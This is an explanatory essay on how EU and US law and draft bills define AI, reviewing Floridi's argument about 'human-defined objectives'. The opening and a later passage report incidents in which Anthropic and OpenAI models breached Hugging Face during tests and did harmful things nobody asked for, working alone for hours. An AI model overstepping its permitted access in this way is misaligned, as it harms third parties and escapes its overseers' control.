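The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

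The legal dispute concerns the AI Act's exemption for research activities, since both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act extends that far. The dispute doesn't depend on who defined Claude's objectives. The Commission can pursue the companies even though the Act doesn't contain Floridi's phrase, and if the Commission fails, the research exemption will probably be the reason.

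### Existential risk and "agency without intelligence"

Floridi expected his consensus to disappoint anyone who warns that AI is an alien intelligence that may dominate people and treat them like pets. "Existential risks can be left to Hollywood movies," he wrote. He added that EU and US regulators were not taking such ideas seriously, "or at least so it seems" in the Commission proposal.

He was wise to hedge. The 2023 Executive Order includes the evasion of human control through deception among the serious risks that powerful models might pose. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions the speech in its review of the assumptions behind such fears. Whether or not these officials were right, they were regulators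 taking the idea seriously while their definitions of AI included, or had recently included, the phrase "human-defined objectives".

Floridi has a better argument for human responsibility elsewhere in his work, based on the view that AI systems act effectively, solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding or intention. He set it out in a March 2023 editorial, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, nine months before the letter, and has developed it since. His latest book appeared in Spanish in 2026 as *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"). The Moritz College of Law abstract for his lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes AI as "a radically new kind of agency".

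In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi compares AI to a dishwasher. A person and a machine can both produce clean dishes, but the dishes don't show how either did it. He also imagines an AI system assembling a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *School of Athens*. Someone watching sees philosophers and sky appear and assumes the system understands the picture, but the system is fitting together blank white pieces by their shapes. Floridi calls the belief that such systems understand "a new form of animism".

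If this is right, an AI system intends nothing, so nobody can sensibly blame it, whether its objectives came from a programmer, a rule or a billion web pages. The conclusion Floridi wanted in 2023 therefore follows without the words "human-defined", and it holds even for the incidents at Anthropic, where systems did harmful things that nobody had asked for. Whether AI lacks intention is the question that matters for blame, though philosophers still dispute the answer.

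Floridi's later view also allows for a system that departs from what people want without having a mind of its own, which the letter seemed to rule out. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that he distinguishes artificial agency from both human intentionality and mechanical determinism. The paper's own account of AI's "computational agency", which it says overlaps almost perfectly with Floridi's, includes systems misaligned with human goals. The OECD's "implicit" objectives therefore need not be science fiction.

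Timaite and Castelle's warning about the word "agentic" also applies to the new term "artificial agency", since a company might welcome a philosopher calling its product an agent. Floridi does not appear to want to help such companies. In the interview he complains that the people who run the large technology companies are accountable only to the markets, and that there is too little competition to restrain them.

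Floridi has not softened his view of existential risk. He told Public Seminar that the singularity, a predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, is "akin to astrology", and that debating it would only give it credibility. He recommends making fun of it, for example by pointing out that AI struggles with simple tasks. That joke is now outdated, since the models in Anthropic's incidents worked alone for between roughly 10 and 34 hours. AI's lack of understanding isn't very reassuring either, because on Floridi's own account a system can complete an enormous puzzle without knowing what the picture shows, and it could presumably do a great deal of damage in the same way.

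## Have EU and US law come to share a definition since 2023?

The definitions in EU law and US federal law now differ more in wording than the two texts Floridi compared. The EU adopted the OECD's 2023 definition, while the US kept the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's earlier text.

### How the EU took up the newer wording

The Council and Parliament began negotiating in 2023 with quite different definitions. The Council's was slightly narrower than the Commission's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022). It required "elements of autonomy" and the use of machine learning or of logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and it let the Commission specify the technical elements of the latter in further regulation. Parliament's version, which the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) quotes, mentioned neither techniques nor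 inference and left "content" out of its examples of outputs.

The *National Law Review* described Parliament's text as aligned with the OECD's definition, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) described it as an attempt to align more closely. But at the time, the OECD's official definition still included the phrase "human-defined objectives".

The compromise, announced on 9 December 2023, adopted the OECD's new approach, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*. The OECD wording included language from each side's position: Parliament's "explicit or implicit objectives" and the Council's "infers". Most EU governments had also approved the wording at the OECD a month earlier, which probably made it easier to accept.

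The negotiators gave a different reason. They wanted "sufficiently clear criteria" for telling AI from simpler software, according to IEU Monitoring. That was optimistic, since the OECD itself sees no clear line between the two, and the Commission soon took conflicting positions on whether regression counts as AI.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The definition of AI began to apply on 2 February 2025, together with the bans on certain AI practices, because people need to know what counts as AI to comply with the bans. The Commission did not formally adopt its guidelines on the definition until July 2025.

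### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU had a good opportunity to revise the definition in 2026, when it amended the Act to make compliance easier. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved them on 29 June. The amending regulation was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026).

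The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act unchanged. It rewrites only one of the Act's other definitions, "safety component", and adds two terms for smaller companies.

One test for high-risk AI in products is whether it is a "safety component". The legislators thought the old wording of that term was unclear and might impose the heaviest duties on systems that didn't warrant them. Under the new wording, a component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The fridge that learns when its owners cook is still AI, but its maker now has a clearer argument that it isn't high-risk.

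The Omnibus makes a larger change for machinery makers. It moves machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and it requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot that runs on a neural network still meets the same definition of AI, but most of its maker's duties will be in a different regulation. Legislators were able to change the burden on companies without reopening the debate over how to define AI.

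One of the other amendments that bear on Floridi's arguments bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for that purpose, or if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't added adequate safeguards. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone at the company made producing such material the system's objective.

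The Omnibus also restates the Act's rules on data, which include a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that don't use "techniques involving the training of AI models". This rule implies that some AI involves no training, which is further evidence that the Act can cover a medical expert system with handwritten rules.

The Omnibus provides for codes that describe types of AI system and the technologies behind them, rather like the Commission's old annex. The codes only show which systems an assessment body is competent to check, and they don't determine what counts as AI.

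### The statute outlives the 2023 Executive Order

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked the 2023 Executive Order that Floridi discussed, by Executive Order 14148. The 2023 order had lasted less than fifteen months. The definition in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, an unofficial copy of the code, still contains "human-defined objectives", and the notes below it record the revocation.

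The definition survived the revocation of Biden's order because Biden had taken it from a statute, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Three days after the revocation, Trump's order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025) used the same definition, from 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The order also directs officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy.

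The 2023 Executive Order's useful separate definition of generative AI has disappeared, and Trump's January order defines only AI. Floridi's complaint about the missing word "content" is therefore a little stronger now than when he made it, though the OECD's explanation of the word still answers most of it.

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opposes state regulation of AI but does not define AI. It directs the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. States with onerous laws can lose some federal broadband money. Without a definition, officials must decide whether, for example, a state law on credit scores calculated by logistic regression is a "State AI law", and their decision could affect the state's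 funding.

### The other federal definition

Floridi treats the 2023 Executive Order as Washington's view, but the federal government had two definitions of AI at the time and still has both. The older one is in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It has five parts, and a technology needs to fit only one:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience
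- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
- systems that people designed to think or act like a human
- techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- systems that people designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals

None of the five parts requires a person to have defined the system's objectives.

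Section 238(g) matters mostly inside government. Congress used its definition of AI in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which deals with federal agencies' own AI. The White House budget office used it in memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, on how agencies should manage the AI they use. The memorandum implemented Biden's 2023 Executive Order, but the order defined AI differently. Trump's January 2025 order required the budget office to revise the memorandum within 60 days, and the replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, kept the section 238(g) definition.

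The 2024 memorandum also matches EU law on a point Floridi could not have known about. Under the memorandum, systems whose behaviour follows only "human-defined rules" are not AI, and Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes much the same systems. A thermostat with a fixed rule would presumably fall outside both definitions. This is a closer match in coverage than anything in the definitions Floridi compared, and here "human-defined" helps describe what AI is not.

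### Drafts in Congress

Three drafts from 2026 each treat the statutory definition differently. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, 2026) adopts it. The bill defines chatbots separately, as services that produce "new expressive content or responses" their developers have not fully predetermined, so the absence of the word "content" from the statutory definition causes no trouble there.

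Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, keeps the statutory definition of AI and adds one for an "artificial intelligence system". This covers software and tools that use machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence", so the new definition still depends on knowing what AI is. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation. Floridi wanted a law that covered the clever fridge without hurting its maker. Lieu's bill would probably achieve a similar result by excluding the fridge.

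The most ambitious draft is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released it on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Mollenkamp (2026) notes that the release came days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

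This draft would put both federal traditions of defining AI into a single Act. Its main definition repeats the first four parts of section 238(g) almost word for word, so it does not mention "human-defined objectives". It drops the part about acting rationally, which is the closest to Russell and Norvig's textbook. The draft also amends the existing statutory definition, but only to make it define the abbreviation "AI" along with the full term, so "human-defined objectives" would remain in the code.

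The draft's main safety duties don't depend on either definition, so the overlap would matter less than it seems to. The duties apply to developers of "frontier models", which are broad, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the developer and its affiliates had over $50 million in revenue the year before. Checking the revenue and the number of operations could settle most cases. A threshold in computing operations is close in spirit to Schuett's advice to define particular designs or capabilities instead of AI.

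The draft's definition of a developer is also a better place for Floridi's concern about people. The section on state laws defines a developer as a person or entity that "determines training or fine-tuning objectives" and carries out or directs the training. The human choice of objectives then helps identify who is responsible, rather than which machines the law covers. The definition would still apply if a model learned an objective that its developer never chose.

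The same section would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. They could still enforce general laws and rules on what happens after a developer deploys a model. Floridi worried that companies would take AI out of their products to avoid regulation, but under this law a company facing strict state rules on development might want its product to count as an AI model so that those rules would be blocked.

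### The states and the European treaty

Several US states have adopted definitions similar to the EU's. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, as first enacted, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 define an AI system in nearly identical words. Both refer to "any explicit or implicit objective" and to a system that "infers" how to generate outputs. California adopted a common definition for several of its codes in 2024 and used it again in its 2025 law on frontier models. That definition also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", but it begins with an "engineered or machine-based system", which combines ISO's opening words with the OECD's.

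The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, a law on the safety of frontier models, repeated the older US statutory definition, including "human-defined objectives". The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, so the wording may have changed.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, also uses the 2023 OECD definition almost verbatim. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU and the United States both signed the treaty on the first day, but its obligations bind only those that ratify it.

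| Text | Objectives | OECD definition it follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | explicit or implicit | 2023 |
| US statutory definition | human-defined | 2019 |
| Section 238(g) | no requirement that people define them | neither |
| Colorado (2024), Texas (2025) and California (2024 and 2025) | explicit or implicit | 2023 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | human-defined | 2019 |
| Council of Europe convention | explicit or implicit | 2023 |

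On objectives, Texas law matches EU law rather than US federal law. The federal government's position is also odd. The United States belongs to the OECD, whose Council makes such decisions by consensus and approved the new definition on 8 November 2023. Nine days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that used the old one. His administration endorsed the new wording again by signing the convention in 2024, but only Congress can change the statute.

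Congress doesn't seem to have kept "human-defined" for Floridi's reasons. Obernolte and Trahan would keep the phrase when editing the sentence that contains it, but leave it out of their own definition. Inertia is a more likely explanation, because other laws and orders use the statutory definition and changing it could alter the scope of all of them at once.

### The same definition with different duties

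If Congress adopted the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, American companies would gain almost no new duties, because the National AI Initiative Act, which contains the current US definition, deals largely with federal research, coordination and advice. In the EU, a large body of rules depends on the definition. DLA Piper (2026) lists those that remain after the Omnibus: bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency obligations, rules for general-purpose models, conformity assessment, market surveillance and sanctions.

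Biden and Trump used the same American definition for opposite policies, Biden in an order on making AI safe and Trump in an order to find and remove obstacles to American dominance in AI. Blackburn's draft would use it in requiring publicly traded companies, among others, to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

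An app that turns ordinary photographs into realistic nude images is AI under both the EU and US definitions. The EU now bans companies from selling it without adequate safeguards, while the US statutory definition places no duty on the app's maker. An American who publishes such an image of someone without their consent can still go to prison under the Take It Down Act of 2025, but that law covers fakes made with AI or any other software, so the prosecutor doesn't need a definition of AI.
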